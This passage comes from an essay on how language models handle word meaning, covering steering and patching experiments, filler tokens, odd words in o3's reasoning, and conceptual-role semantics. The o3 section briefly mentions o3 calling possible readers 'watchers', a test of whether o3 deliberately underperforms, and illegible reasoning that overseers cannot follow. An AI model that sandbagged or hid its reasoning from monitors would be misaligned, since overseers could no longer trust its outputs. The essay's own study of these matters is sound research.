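The researchers then looked at how the vectors for the renamed actions changed as the model reasoned. For each set of names, they averaged the vectors for an action's name over many puzzles at a given point in the reasoning. They subtracted the average for all the actions in the set, which leaves what distinguishes one action from the others. If $r_a^N$ is the average vector for action $a$ under the set of names $N$, and $A$ is the set of actions, the result is

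$$\tilde r_a^N = r_a^N - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}^N$$

Averaging $\tilde r_a^N$ over all the sets of names gives a shared vector for each action. What is specific to "attack", "whisper" and "plant" should largely cancel out, leaving what the words have in common when they stand for picking up a block.

Vectors for the same action under different names became much more alike as the reasoning went on. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, typically when the model stopped examining single actions and began to combine them into plans. Each action's vectors also moved away from the shared vectors of other actions. In the deeper layers, the vectors grouped by action rather than by name.

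Even in the normal puzzle, the vectors for "pick up" and the other actions started out quite unlike the shared vectors and later became more similar to them, so the process is not just a way of handling strange names. It also does not require special training in reasoning. When the researchers gave QwQ's reasoning to the ordinary language model that Alibaba had developed QwQ from, that model's vectors changed in much the same way, only slightly more slowly.

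The vectors may have become similar partly because the names appeared in similar sentences. One picks up a single block but stacks one block on another, so the words around a name reveal something about the action, and a contextual representation includes information from those words. Indeed, the vectors for "stack" and "unstack", which both involve two blocks, were closer to each other than to those for the other two actions. These results concern only the information in the vectors, and we need interventions to find out whether the model uses it.

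#### Adding the learned vectors early

If the later vectors help the model to solve the puzzle, supplying them early should improve its accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues took vectors from a late stage of successful attempts and mixed them into the model's own vectors between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of its reasoning on new puzzles. Wherever the name of an action or a description appeared, they replaced the model's vector $h$ with

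$$h' = \tfrac{2}{3}h + \tfrac{1}{3}v$$

where $v$ is the learned vector, and then rescaled the result to the original length of $h$. This kind of intervention is called steering.

With the "attack" names, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, but this was the best result among four layers for one of the sets that responded most. The average gains over 14 sets of names were much smaller:

| Layer | Vectors from the same names | Shared vectors |
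|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.57 points | 1.79 points |
| 30 | 0.64 points | 1.36 points |
| 40 | 0.57 points | 1.43 points |
| 50 | 0.36 points | 0.93 points |

The largest gain, 1.79 points, is about 25 more solved puzzles out of 1,400. Random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.36 points, so the gain there probably does not come from disturbance alone. But the statistical evidence is weak. Three of the eight gains in the table pass the usual test, in which chance must produce such a result less than 5% of the time. The figure for the strongest is 2.1%. Correcting for eight comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.6%, which none of the gains meets.

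Random vectors improved accuracy in the early layers. Kharlapenko and colleagues think noise there weakens the misleading associations of words like "attack", which fits the poor results with misleading names. Because random vectors can also help, an improvement alone does not show that the inserted vectors had the right content. In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave each action the vector of a different one, such as using the vector for stacking on the word for picking up. This reduced accuracy in the middle layers, as one would expect if the vectors represent particular actions. From about layer 30, however, the wrong vectors helped roughly as much as the right ones, perhaps because they contain something common to all the actions in the puzzle.

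#### Replacing or removing the vectors

A further experiment comes closer to a substitution test. Between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, the researchers completely replaced the model's vectors for the names with vectors built from the shared ones, so "attack" and "whisper" received the same vector when they stood for the same action. As a control, the researchers assigned the same vectors to the wrong actions. The model solved more puzzles with the right assignment than with the wrong one, so it makes some use of the information about each action in the shared vectors.

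The control was essential because the model kept a reasonable accuracy even when all four actions had the same vector. If that counted as passing a substitution test, "pick up" and "put down" would have the same meaning. The model could probably recover the difference from the rest of the text, because it had already processed the rules and 2,000 tokens of reasoning before the replacement began, and attention can still draw on the vectors from that part.

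Finally, the researchers subtracted the learned vectors from the model's own, expecting accuracy to fall. It fell by 2.9 percentage points more than when they subtracted vectors belonging to the wrong actions, with a margin of 1.06 points. The difference was 2.3 points in the other range of layers they tried. The direction of the effect supports the idea that the model uses these vectors, but most of its ability to solve the puzzles either survived without them or never depended on them.

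The experiments give good evidence that words with the same role in the puzzle acquire similar vectors, and modest evidence that this similarity helps the model. They don't fully meet Harding's standard for use, because the researchers measured only whether the final plan was correct. Suppose we insert the vector for picking up a block wherever the model writes "succumb", its word for putting one down. If the vector represents the action, the model should start to make specific mistakes, such as trying to "succumb" a block when its hand is empty. Testing for these predicted mistakes would reveal much more about the vector's content than measuring a change in overall accuracy.

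### Why the mapping needs limits

The example with Juana and Kristi assumed that one vector represents only the giver's position. In practice, this information may be spread over many numbers that also carry other information. Researchers therefore use a mapping that converts the whole vector into a new list of numbers, a few of which are meant to represent the giver's position. They exchange only those numbers between the two runs and then convert the result back. They usually train the mapping so that the model's outputs after the exchange match the predictions as often as possible.

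This creates a problem if the mapping can be as complicated as we like. Sutter and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, there is always a mapping that makes a network match any algorithm for its task perfectly. The main assumptions are:

- Different inputs always lead to different vectors in every layer.
- In every layer, some vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
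- The network solves the task.

They also assume that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, which is true of texts.

The vectors contain enough information to identify the inputs, much as in the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts lead to different final vectors. A sufficiently complicated mapping can therefore distinguish the entries that came from the text about Omar from those that came from the text about Juana. It can then compute the answer that the algorithm would give, "Kristi", and produce a vector that makes the later layers output this name. The prediction comes true only because the mapping has computed the answer that the model was supposed to compute.

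Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the task with the two names. With a flexible mapping, the outputs matched the predictions 100% of the time, even in models that still had their random starting numbers and could not do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. In another experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs were of the same kind, with the items equal in both pairs or different in both. With a flexible mapping, its outputs matched the predictions over 80% of the time before it had learned anything.

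The choice of mapping can also change the conclusions about a trained network. The small network's results did not differ between layers with flexible mappings, but with linear mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the space of vectors, they were much worse in the third layer than in the first. A researcher who used only linear mappings could reasonably conclude that the network represents the equalities mainly in its early layers.

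The proof does not guarantee that anyone can find the right mapping from limited data. The flexible mappings failed to match one of the three algorithms tried on the small network, apparently because they were still not complicated enough. A mapping trained for Pythia with one set of names had a low success rate when tested with another. It seems to have learned how to handle particular names instead of finding where the model represents the giver's position.

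An older version of this problem concerns what it takes for any physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. Geiger and colleagues recount that early accounts required only a mapping between the system's states and the computation's steps. Critics argued that such mappings are too easy to find, and many philosophers came to think that stricter conditions were needed. Geiger and colleagues agree that there must be limits, and point out that what an internal state represents depends partly on which computation it takes part in, so allowing too many mappings also yields too many representations. They think the best way to decide which mappings to allow is by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict new behaviour.

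This seems the right reply, and the failure with new names shows how it can work. But a limit on the mappings needs a reason, just as excluding a context from a substitution test does. Allowing only linear mappings is reasonable if the model stores the relevant information linearly, but otherwise they may miss a representation that the model uses. Sutter and colleagues found that in the largest Pythia model they tested, the success of linear mappings followed the model's progress on the task more closely than the success of flexible ones did. They were inclined to take this as support for linear mappings but could not justify the inference formally.

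The experiments on QwQ-32B largely avoid the problem because Kharlapenko and colleagues computed their vectors by averaging and subtraction, without training a mapping to produce the desired answers. When a study does train a mapping, a sensible precaution is to repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If the mapping succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is no evidence of what that model represents.

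## When a word can be removed or replaced without effect

Deleting a word is the limiting case of replacing it, so the definition of behavioural substitutability needs only a small change. Let $c[\,]$ be the context $c$ with the gap closed up. A term $a$ is idle for a model $M$ over a set of contexts $C$ if

$$d\big(P_M(\cdot \mid c[a]),\ P_M(\cdot \mid c[\,])\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } c \text{ in } C$$

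If removing or replacing a word does not change what the model does, that does not prove the word means nothing to the model, nor does a change prove that it means something.

A word can often be removed without effect because it is redundant. "Free" adds almost nothing to "Every visitor gets a free gift", but it matters in "The museum is free on Sundays". If we ask a model for the population of Paris, the capital of France, it will probably give the same answer without "the capital of France". But if the conversation has been about Texas, which also has a Paris, removing the phrase could change the answer. We could conclude that a word means nothing only if we knew that removing it had no effect in any context, and, as with contextual equivalence, no number of tests can establish that.

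A meaningless word can also change a model's answer. If we insert the nonsense word "blorft" into "How many words are there in this sentence?", a competent model's answer should rise from eight to nine. We could exclude this context because it is about words, as we excluded questions about spelling, but that would not cover every case, because meaningless text can also help a model with questions that have nothing to do with words.

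### How a row of dots can help

Filler tokens are uninformative text, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) reports that earlier researchers had found that filler did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5. A commenter on *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a reason to expect this: text that is the same for every task can't provide information about any particular task. This is true of the dots themselves, but the model computes a new vector at each dot, and attention lets that vector draw on the question.

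Pfau and colleagues showed that a small four-layer model can learn to exploit this. Its task was to decide whether a list of two-digit numbers contains three whose first digits add up to a multiple of ten and whose second digits do too. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 does, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. One method is to add up every pair and then look for a third number that completes it. With enough dots, the vector at each dot can hold the sum of one pair. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it failed on longer lists, even with five times as many training steps. It learned to use the dots only because its training also included solutions that wrote out the sums of all the pairs. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones.

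Larger models have since become able to benefit from filler text without special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats...*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 competition problems with no written reasoning. It got 45% right without filler and 51% right when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots gave 50%, and 300 words of "lorem ipsum" dummy text gave 51%. The prompt told the model that the filler was extra space to process the problem, but accuracy was still 50.4% without this explanation.

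The three kinds of filler are almost interchangeable here in their effect on accuracy, even though "37" and "dolor" are not synonyms. Filler can also do harm: on arithmetic problems, counting to 100 reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53% to 32%.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found that filler dots raised accuracy on puzzles made of linked equations from 31% to 61% in the open model DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in another, Kimi K2. They also used questions that required two facts, such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" For these questions, they converted the vectors at the filler positions into token scores, as the model does with its final vector. The first atomic number tended to appear at the early dots, the second at later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered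 incorrectly, both atomic numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

The researchers then used a form of patching to test whether the model relies on these vectors. They formed 500 pairs of questions that add the same number to different facts, for example adding 93 to Mozart's age at death in one question and to another fact in the other. In each pair, they copied what the model had stored at the dots for the first question into its run on the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of pairs. In a similar experiment on questions with two facts, copying just the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of copying the whole filler region.

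These vectors come close to meeting Harding's first two criteria for a representation, since they carry information about the intermediate numbers and the model uses it. But the dot itself doesn't mean any of those numbers, because the same dot, with the same embedding, goes with 74 (the atomic number of tungsten) in one question and 35 (Mozart's age at death) in another. The content belongs to the contextual representation, and the token just gives the model a place to compute it. Dots are therefore a clear case of a word that affects a model's answers without contributing a meaning of its own. The choice of token still matters somewhat, since Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled numbers or letters helped less than ordered ones.

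### Strange words in o3's reasoning

OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Parts of this reasoning are full of words that do not seem to belong, especially "marinade", "disclaim", "illusions" and "vantage". *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes the passage "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". On one set of difficult science questions, o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as people do in ordinary web text. GPT-5 later used some of the same words.

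A LessWrong user asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku and inserted the words between the instructions, in phrases such as "marinade disclaim illusions" and "disclaim vantage overshadow overshadow". o3 made the puzzle without mentioning them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" and "glitch neural buffer buffer" instead, o3 called the odd words a stylistic choice. The user tentatively suggested that the strange words work as padding that pushes the model's internal state in some simple direction without meaning anything.

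Another user was not convinced, for several reasons:

- The comparison seemed to rest on very few runs, and o3 gives different responses to the same prompt.
- Users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, so o3 may have remarked on the strange words in a part that the summary left out.
- Models see a lot of stray text in training, such as badly copied web pages, and usually do best to ignore it.
- "Glitch" suggests a theme for a puzzle, while "disclaim" does not.

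This user ran the "glitch" prompt again, and o3 referred to the inserted words only by saying that it wanted "a more glitchy feel". The user also replaced the strange words with related ones, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions". This time o3 noted that the prompt mentioned "renouncing references", which might mean that the user wanted no sources. The user could not explain this, since the prompt did not mention references, but o3 may have read "sauce" as internet slang for "source". If so, o3 did interpret one of the near-synonyms, but we can't tell from a single run whether it would have treated "marinade" differently.

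Even a well-controlled version of this experiment would not show whether o3 relies on the strange words it writes in its own reasoning. It could rely on them there but ignore them in a user's prompt. Similarly, a person may not understand a shopping list in someone else's shorthand, though the writer can use it.

### Padding, leftovers or meaning

Filler has improved models' accuracy, so padding is a serious possibility. When given a few examples and told not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the linked equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots, and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. GPT-5's reasoning has also contained rows of dots. A commenter under 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every row in one published set of excerpts had exactly 16 dots.

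The words may instead be a by-product of training. o3 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes everything it wrote in a successful attempt slightly more probable. If the model happened to repeat "illusions" on the way to a correct answer, training makes it more likely to do so again, even if the word contributed nothing. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. Meta observed something similar in a model trained to write code. Gibberish usually lowered the model's rewards and became rarer at first, but it could increase later, once training had reinforced some successful attempts that contained it.

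There is some evidence that o3's repetitions are more likely a side effect of training than a technique for solving problems. Researchers who studied an earlier version of o3 report that it already used some words in unusual ways, but that the long loops came almost entirely from later safety training, which was not meant to make o3 better at solving problems.

In other passages the odd words do seem to mean something. o3 uses "watchers" for people who might read its reasoning. It writes "overshadows user instruction" where "overrides" would be the normal word, since the developer's instructions outrank the user's. It also writes "They disclaim:" before a statement that models which do extremely well at physics will not be deployed, where "disclaim" means roughly "warn" or "state". But "we can elegantly pick overshadow to appear not incompetent" reads better without "overshadow". The form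 of the word may matter too. "Overshadow" is a single token for o3, while "overshadows" is three other tokens, so the model could treat one strangely and the other normally.

In one test of whether o3 deliberately underperforms, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". The user who had suggested that the word was padding took this as evidence against the idea, since filler doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. That is reasonable, but the phrase could just as well be a leftover, because language models easily fall into repeating themselves. The count also makes "marinade" a poor candidate for a substitution test. It is probably better to test the whole phrase as a unit, much as Quine treated "bachelor of arts" as one long word.

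Replacing a word in different ways should help to separate these explanations:

| If the word is | Deleting it | Replacing it with dots | Replacing it with an ordinary word that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Worse results | Same results | Same results |
| A leftover | Same results | Same results | Same results |
| Meaningful in its context | Worse results | Worse results | Same results |

1a3orn makes similar predictions for deletion and lists further possibilities, including that nonsense helps a model break out of a repetitive line of thought. In that case, deleting a few words might not matter, but deleting a long stretch would. The table also doesn't separate meaningful but redundant words from leftovers. The same word could belong in different rows in different passages, which seems quite likely for "disclaim".

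### Invented notation in Claude's reasoning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, describes a related phenomenon. During long attempts at a few training tasks, the model reasoned in "invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis". It usually returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or replied to a person. The worst examples, which Anthropic calls illegible, came from a card puzzle.

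Some of this text is easier to read than o3's loops. "8♥→CELL-✗-FULL" presumably means that the eight of hearts can't go into a spare cell because the cells are full. Skull emojis often follow such notes and seem to mark dead ends. If we deleted a skull after "FULL", the model might well continue in the same way, because "FULL" already shows that the move is impossible. The skull would then have no effect in that context, although its meaning is fairly clear. Text can also look strange to people even when its words have ordinary meanings. In another transcript, a Chinese word that means roughly "prove" appears in the middle of an English sentence, where "proves" would fit.

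### Testing words inside the reasoning

Before testing what a strange word does, researchers should check that it comes from the model and not from a faulty setup. A paper by Jozdien had reported very illegible reasoning in DeepSeek's R1 model. Nostalgebraist ran the same experiment through a different hosting company in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%. Jozdien accepted that a faulty setup had probably contaminated the original results.

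Their discussion also showed that calling text useless is ambiguous. A strange passage might be worse than clear reasoning but still better than no reasoning, so a test has to compare it with both.

Suppose a model writes "disclaim" halfway through its reasoning. In a better experiment, researchers would stop there, delete the word, and have the model write the rest again many times. They would do the same with the word left in place, and with replacements such as dots, an unrelated word and "warn", then compare the final answers and the reasoning that leads to them. Keeping the old ending would hide much of the effect, because the model wrote it after "disclaim" and may have already acted on that word.

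In a comment under 1a3orn's post, Jozdien expected results to get slightly worse without the strange words, but pointed out that this could happen just because the edited text is unfamiliar to the model. Researchers could control for this by deleting clearly redundant ordinary words from other parts of the same reasoning and measuring how much worse the results get. If deleting "disclaim" made them no worse than that, the word would have no effect of its own there.

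Outsiders can't run this experiment on o3 because OpenAI doesn't let them edit the model's reasoning, and the company's open model, gpt-oss-120b, doesn't use the strange words. They could start with the dots that Kimi K2.5 writes. Since the dots improve the model's accuracy but have no meaning of their own, a sound test should classify them as padding.

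## From sharing a meaning to having one: the conceptual-role view

Behavioural substitutability is a relation between two terms, so a test for it can show at most that they match. Two terms could match because neither has a meaning, so a match doesn't show that either has one. In *From a Logical Point of View*, Quine distinguished having a meaning, which he called significance, from having the same meaning, which is synonymy, and substitution addresses only the second. He wrote that useful talk about meanings is about these two things, and he thought both needed explaining, preferably in terms of behaviour.

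### Tokens that mean nothing

Most vocabularies contain tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain that developers usually build the vocabulary from a different, smaller collection of text than the one they train on. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, includes fragments of usernames. Developers also reserve some tokens so that other people can give them a use later. In the models Land and Bartolo examined, badly under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

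If a model has separate tables for reading and writing tokens, training adjusts an embedding in the reading table only when its token occurs in the text. Many developers also apply weight decay, which shrinks the embeddings slightly at every step. Unused tokens get only this shrinking, so their embeddings all drift towards zero.

Other models, including Google's Gemma 3, use a single table for both purposes. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, proved that the vectors of unused tokens can converge there too. If $D_t$ is the distance between two of them after $t$ steps of training, then

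$$D_{t+1} \le (1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p)\,D_t$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ the strength of the weight decay, $r$ the greatest possible length of the model's final vector and $p$ the highest probability that the model gives to either token. A well-trained model gives almost no probability to tokens that never occur, so $p$ is close to zero and the distance shrinks. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, say, it would fall by about 0.1% per step, and after 10,000 steps less than 0.005% of it would remain.

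In practice the effect is weaker, especially in large models. Gemma 3 has 99 deliberately unused tokens. Lazić and colleagues measured how closely these tokens' embeddings align, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was 0.78 in the smallest model and 0.24 in the largest, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 for ordinary tokens.

Anyone with access to the model can make two unused tokens' embeddings identical by copying one over the other. Swapping the tokens in a prompt then changes nothing, so they pass the substitution test with a tolerance of zero in every context, including the questions about spelling that separate "sofa" from "couch". The two tokens are closer synonyms for the model than any two English words, but neither means anything, because the model has never learned to connect it with anything.

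### Can a class of interchangeable terms be a meaning?

One possible repair is to define a term's meaning as the class of all terms interchangeable with it. Quine described a construction of this kind in a paper from the 1970s, available in French as *L’usage et sa place dans la signification*. He wrote that once we know what it is for expressions to mean alike, we can define an expression's meaning as the set of all expressions that mean the same as it does.

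A reader of the website AskPhilosophers found this order puzzling, because two pieces of string can have the same length only if each has a length. Peter Smith (2008) began his answer with an example from Frege, whose best-known example of this kind is the direction of a line. We can see whether two lines are parallel without knowing what sort of thing a direction is, and then say that parallel lines have the same direction. So there is nothing wrong with starting from sameness.

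But some tokens have no meaning, while every line has a direction. The two unused tokens are interchangeable, so the repair gives them a shared meaning, which is the class containing both. Even a token that matches no other is interchangeable with itself and gets a class of its own, so no token can be meaningless on this definition.

Quine's version avoids this result because his classes contain only expressions that mean alike, and so mean something. If we replace "mean alike" with "have the same effect on the model", that restriction disappears. We could add it again by admitting only meaningful terms, but then we need another way to find out which terms those are. (With a positive tolerance, the classes aren't even well defined, because substitutability is then not transitive.)

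Someone who knows no Hungarian could learn from a Hungarian thesaurus which words share a meaning, but not what any of them means. But a thesaurus records only one relation between words, and a richer set of relations might do better.

### Meaning as conceptual role

Unlike with an unused token, we can draw many inferences to and from claims that use "sofa". If there is a sofa in the room, there is furniture in the room, and two people can probably sit down. According to conceptual-role semantics, connections like these give a word its meaning.

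The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars laid much of the groundwork for the conceptual-role view in the 1950s. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) discusses the example of inferring from "A is an apple" that A is a fruit. Sellars thought that this inference was good without the premise that all apples are fruit, which logicians traditionally took to be missing, and that accepting such inferences is part of understanding "apple". Gilbert Harman later applied the idea to thought, so that the content of a concept depends on its role in a person's perception, reasoning and decisions. Ned Block defended a version with two components, a role inside the head and a relation to the outside world. He needed the second for cases like Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where two people's words have the same role inside the head but refer to different things.

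Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied this view to language models. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Many meaningful words and phrases have no referent, so reference is not what makes words meaningful in general.
2. A word's role among other concepts explains how people reason with it and apply it to new cases.
3. Meaning therefore consists largely in conceptual role.
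4. Language models have internal states that stand in many of the same relations as human concepts do.
5. Therefore, words have at least part of their human meaning for these models.

To support the first premise, Piantadosi and Hill give examples such as "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "king of San Francisco". There is no such king, but we can still work out that he would live in the Presidio. A defender of reference can fairly reply that we understand the last two phrases because we understand their parts, and words like "king" and "San Francisco" do refer. The examples show that an expression can be meaningful without a referent, but not that a whole language could be. Piantadosi and Hill do not need the stronger claim, because they count reference as an optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others.

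The second premise is more persuasive. Piantadosi and Hill point out that postage stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house or, among intelligent ants, consist of scent. We would still recognise them as stamps, because people (or ants) pay for them and attach them to letters to get them delivered. When credit cards appeared, everyone could see at once that they could buy stamps with them. Piantadosi and Hill also borrow an example from Block, the equation $f = ma$. Most people who learn it cannot say what force or mass ultimately is. The equation relates its three terms to each other without defining any one of them, yet it is far from meaningless.

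The fourth premise is empirical. Piantadosi and Hill argue that nobody can settle it by looking at a model's architecture or training text, because only the relations between its internal states matter. They think text can teach a model these relations because human concepts shaped the text, just as we can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Much of their evidence is that distances between a model's vectors resemble people's judgements of similarity. This is not quite enough, because, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, conceptual-role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to how concepts combine and what follows from them. The experiment that changed a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower is better evidence, because the model's answers to related questions changed too.

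Experts have long disagreed about the conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

#### What a speaker ought to infer

Sellars's successor Robert Brandom holds that meaning depends on what speakers are entitled and committed to infer, which is a matter of social practice. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that language models only propose moves in this practice, and people decide whether the moves are legitimate. That may be right about the public meaning of English words, but it has less force against Harman's version, which is about the role of a state in the system's own thinking.

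Even there, the objection raises a difficulty about mistakes. Suppose a model infers from "whale" to "fish". If the meaning of "whale" for the model is just the set of inferences it makes with the word, then it has not made a mistake about whales, because it means something else by "whale". Arai and Tsugawa look for a standard of correctness in training on people's preferences between answers. This training does provide a standard, but people sometimes prefer wrong answers, so it cannot fully explain what makes an inference correct.

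### How well substitution measures role

If meaning is conceptual role, a substitution test should cover both what leads a model to apply a term and what the model concludes from it. For "feverish" and "running a temperature", "The thermometer showed 39.5 °C. Is she ___?" tests the first, and "She is ___. Should she go to school?" tests the second. Two terms with the same role should pass in both kinds of context. The unused tokens would pass too, but we could tell they have no role, because no evidence would make the model apply them and it would conclude nothing in particular from them.

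The test can still miss differences in role, because a model can reach the same output by different internal routes. Asked whether Tom has a wife, a model may answer "no" for "Tom is a bachelor" because it has learned that bachelors have no wives. For "Tom is an unmarried man", it may instead work out the answer from "married". An unusual context could reveal this difference, such as a story that begins by defining "married" as "owning a boat". The model should then conclude that an unmarried man has no boat, but nothing about whether a bachelor has one.

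A difference in route may not show up in any context. A network could store the same facts twice, once for each term, and use them in the same way. Researchers might then find the difference only by patching, for example if damage to one set of vectors affected "sofa" but not "couch". Whether the terms have the same role depends on how finely we describe roles. A coarse description seems better for judging synonymy, since two people who work out 12 × 15 by different methods do not mean different things by "times".

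### If every connection counts

If a word's role is described so finely that every connection contributes to its meaning, then changing any connection changes the meaning of that word and of every word connected with it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that on such a holistic view, two people would hardly ever mean the same thing, since no two people have exactly the same beliefs and vocabulary. In a language model, one more training step can alter billions of numbers, so on this view it might change the meaning of every word at once.

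The natural response is to count only some connections, but it is hard to say which. Arai and Tsugawa discuss Fodor and Lepore's example of someone who infers that brown cows are dangerous. This inference is part of the role of "brown cow" but comes from neither "brown" nor "cow", although the meaning of the phrase surely comes from its parts. We could exclude the inference because it depends on facts about cows and not on meaning, but that relies on the distinction between fact and meaning that Quine attacked. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the distinction does not apply to a model, because it learns "all bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, as patterns in text. This removes the reason for excluding the inference, but only by letting every pattern count, which is the holism that Fodor and Lepore objected to.

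In *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) accept holism and argue that communication requires only similar meanings, not identical ones. Fodor and Lepore had objected that any two things are similar in some respect, and that we cannot compare positions in two vector spaces with different dimensions. Grindrod and colleagues answer that we should compare a word's nearest neighbours instead of its coordinates. Rotating the whole space changes the words' coordinates but not their neighbours.

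To test how stable a word's nearest neighbours are, they first built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, by counting which words occur within ten places of each other. Then they added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words. All the similarity scores for "know" changed slightly (its similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284), but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. The nearest neighbours of "glass" changed a lot, from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". Stein uses the word only twice, while Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café.

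A larger experiment gave similar results. Grindrod and colleagues trained the older system Word2vec on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, then retrained it with 21 million words of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* added. The eight nearest neighbours of "can" kept their order, and the next two swapped places. The neighbours of "atomism", which occurs 9 times in the Wikipedia articles and 662 times in the encyclopedia, changed more.

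These models are small and old-fashioned, but they show that a holistic system can absorb new text without a large change to every word. It is less clear whether meaning is what stays the same. The second-nearest neighbour of "can" is "must", yet "you can leave" and "you must leave" support different conclusions. A list of neighbours therefore leaves out much of the role that Sellars cared about.

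Critics can also ask how similar two meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that it may succeed by degrees. If you tell your host that you like peas and are then served marrowfat peas, which you dislike, the host has mostly understood you. This seems right, and someone running a substitution test must similarly decide how much change in behaviour to tolerate.

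### Matching contents across minds

Comparing lists of neighbours works only if we can match the words in one system with those in the other. Grindrod and colleagues could match them by spelling, since "know" is the same string in both models, but thoughts and internal vectors have no spelling. John Wentworth and David Lorell took up this problem in *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, a post on LessWrong. When Alice and Bob hear that the fox jumped, each updates some variable in their own picture of the world. Their brains may work quite differently, so we need to explain what makes the content the same. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the semantics of words is the mental content that matches across minds.

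They add that there can't be many candidates for a word's meaning, because children often learn a word from only a few examples. Even all possible pictures made of a million black or white dots can be sorted into two groups in $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways. No child could pick out one of these from examples, so children must already have a short list of likely meanings.

In their simplest model, words stand for clusters of similar things. Alice's clusters approximately match Bob's if three conditions hold:

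- They make the same predictions about new things.
- Within a cluster, the features of a thing are independent of each other, so the cluster accounts for everything the features have in common.
- Either of them could still identify the cluster after ignoring any one feature.

Wentworth and Lorell tried this on a standard dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements per flower. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. Each run's labels carried about 1.57 bits of information, and knowing one run's labels left only 0.22 bits of uncertainty about the other's, so the two runs had found nearly the same clusters. The case was easy because both runs used the same program and the same four features. Wentworth and Lorell admit they cannot yet say where shared features come from, or what happens when two minds make only roughly the same predictions. Their sketch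 for nouns like "teacup" (clusters of shapes) and verbs like "fall" (clusters of movements) has larger gaps.

The proposal improves on substitution because it can compare two different systems. But matching is still a relation of sameness. The same program could find matching clusters in computer-generated numbers, and the labels would not be about flowers. The iris labels are about flowers only because somebody measured flowers. In a comment under the post, Wentworth criticised attempts to extract semantics from a collection of text for a similar reason, because they end in relations between words and include neither the world nor mental content.

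### "Red" and "pain"

Sellars's own account covers more than relations between words. It includes moves from perception into language, as when someone sees a tomato and says "That's red", and moves from language to action, as when someone says "I'll stop" and brakes. Brandom distinguishes "strong" inferentialism, which can include perception, from "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves it out. Arai and Tsugawa concede that a model trained only on text fits hyper-inferentialism at best.

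How much this matters depends on the word. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, defends the possibility of a "pure thinker", which has thoughts but no senses. Piantadosi and Hill offer conceptual role as an alternative to truth conditions, but Chalmers goes further and holds that a pure thinker's inferences could give its thoughts fully truth-conditional content, meaning that there are definite conditions under which they would be true. This is easiest to believe about arithmetic, since nobody has to see anything to understand that seven is prime.

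"Red" is a harder case. Text contains a surprising amount of information about how colours are related. Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colours, and another in which large models could match their colour words to real colours after a few examples. A person blind from birth can also know that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that ripe tomatoes are red. We would normally say that this person understands much of what "red" means, but cannot use the word as sighted people do.

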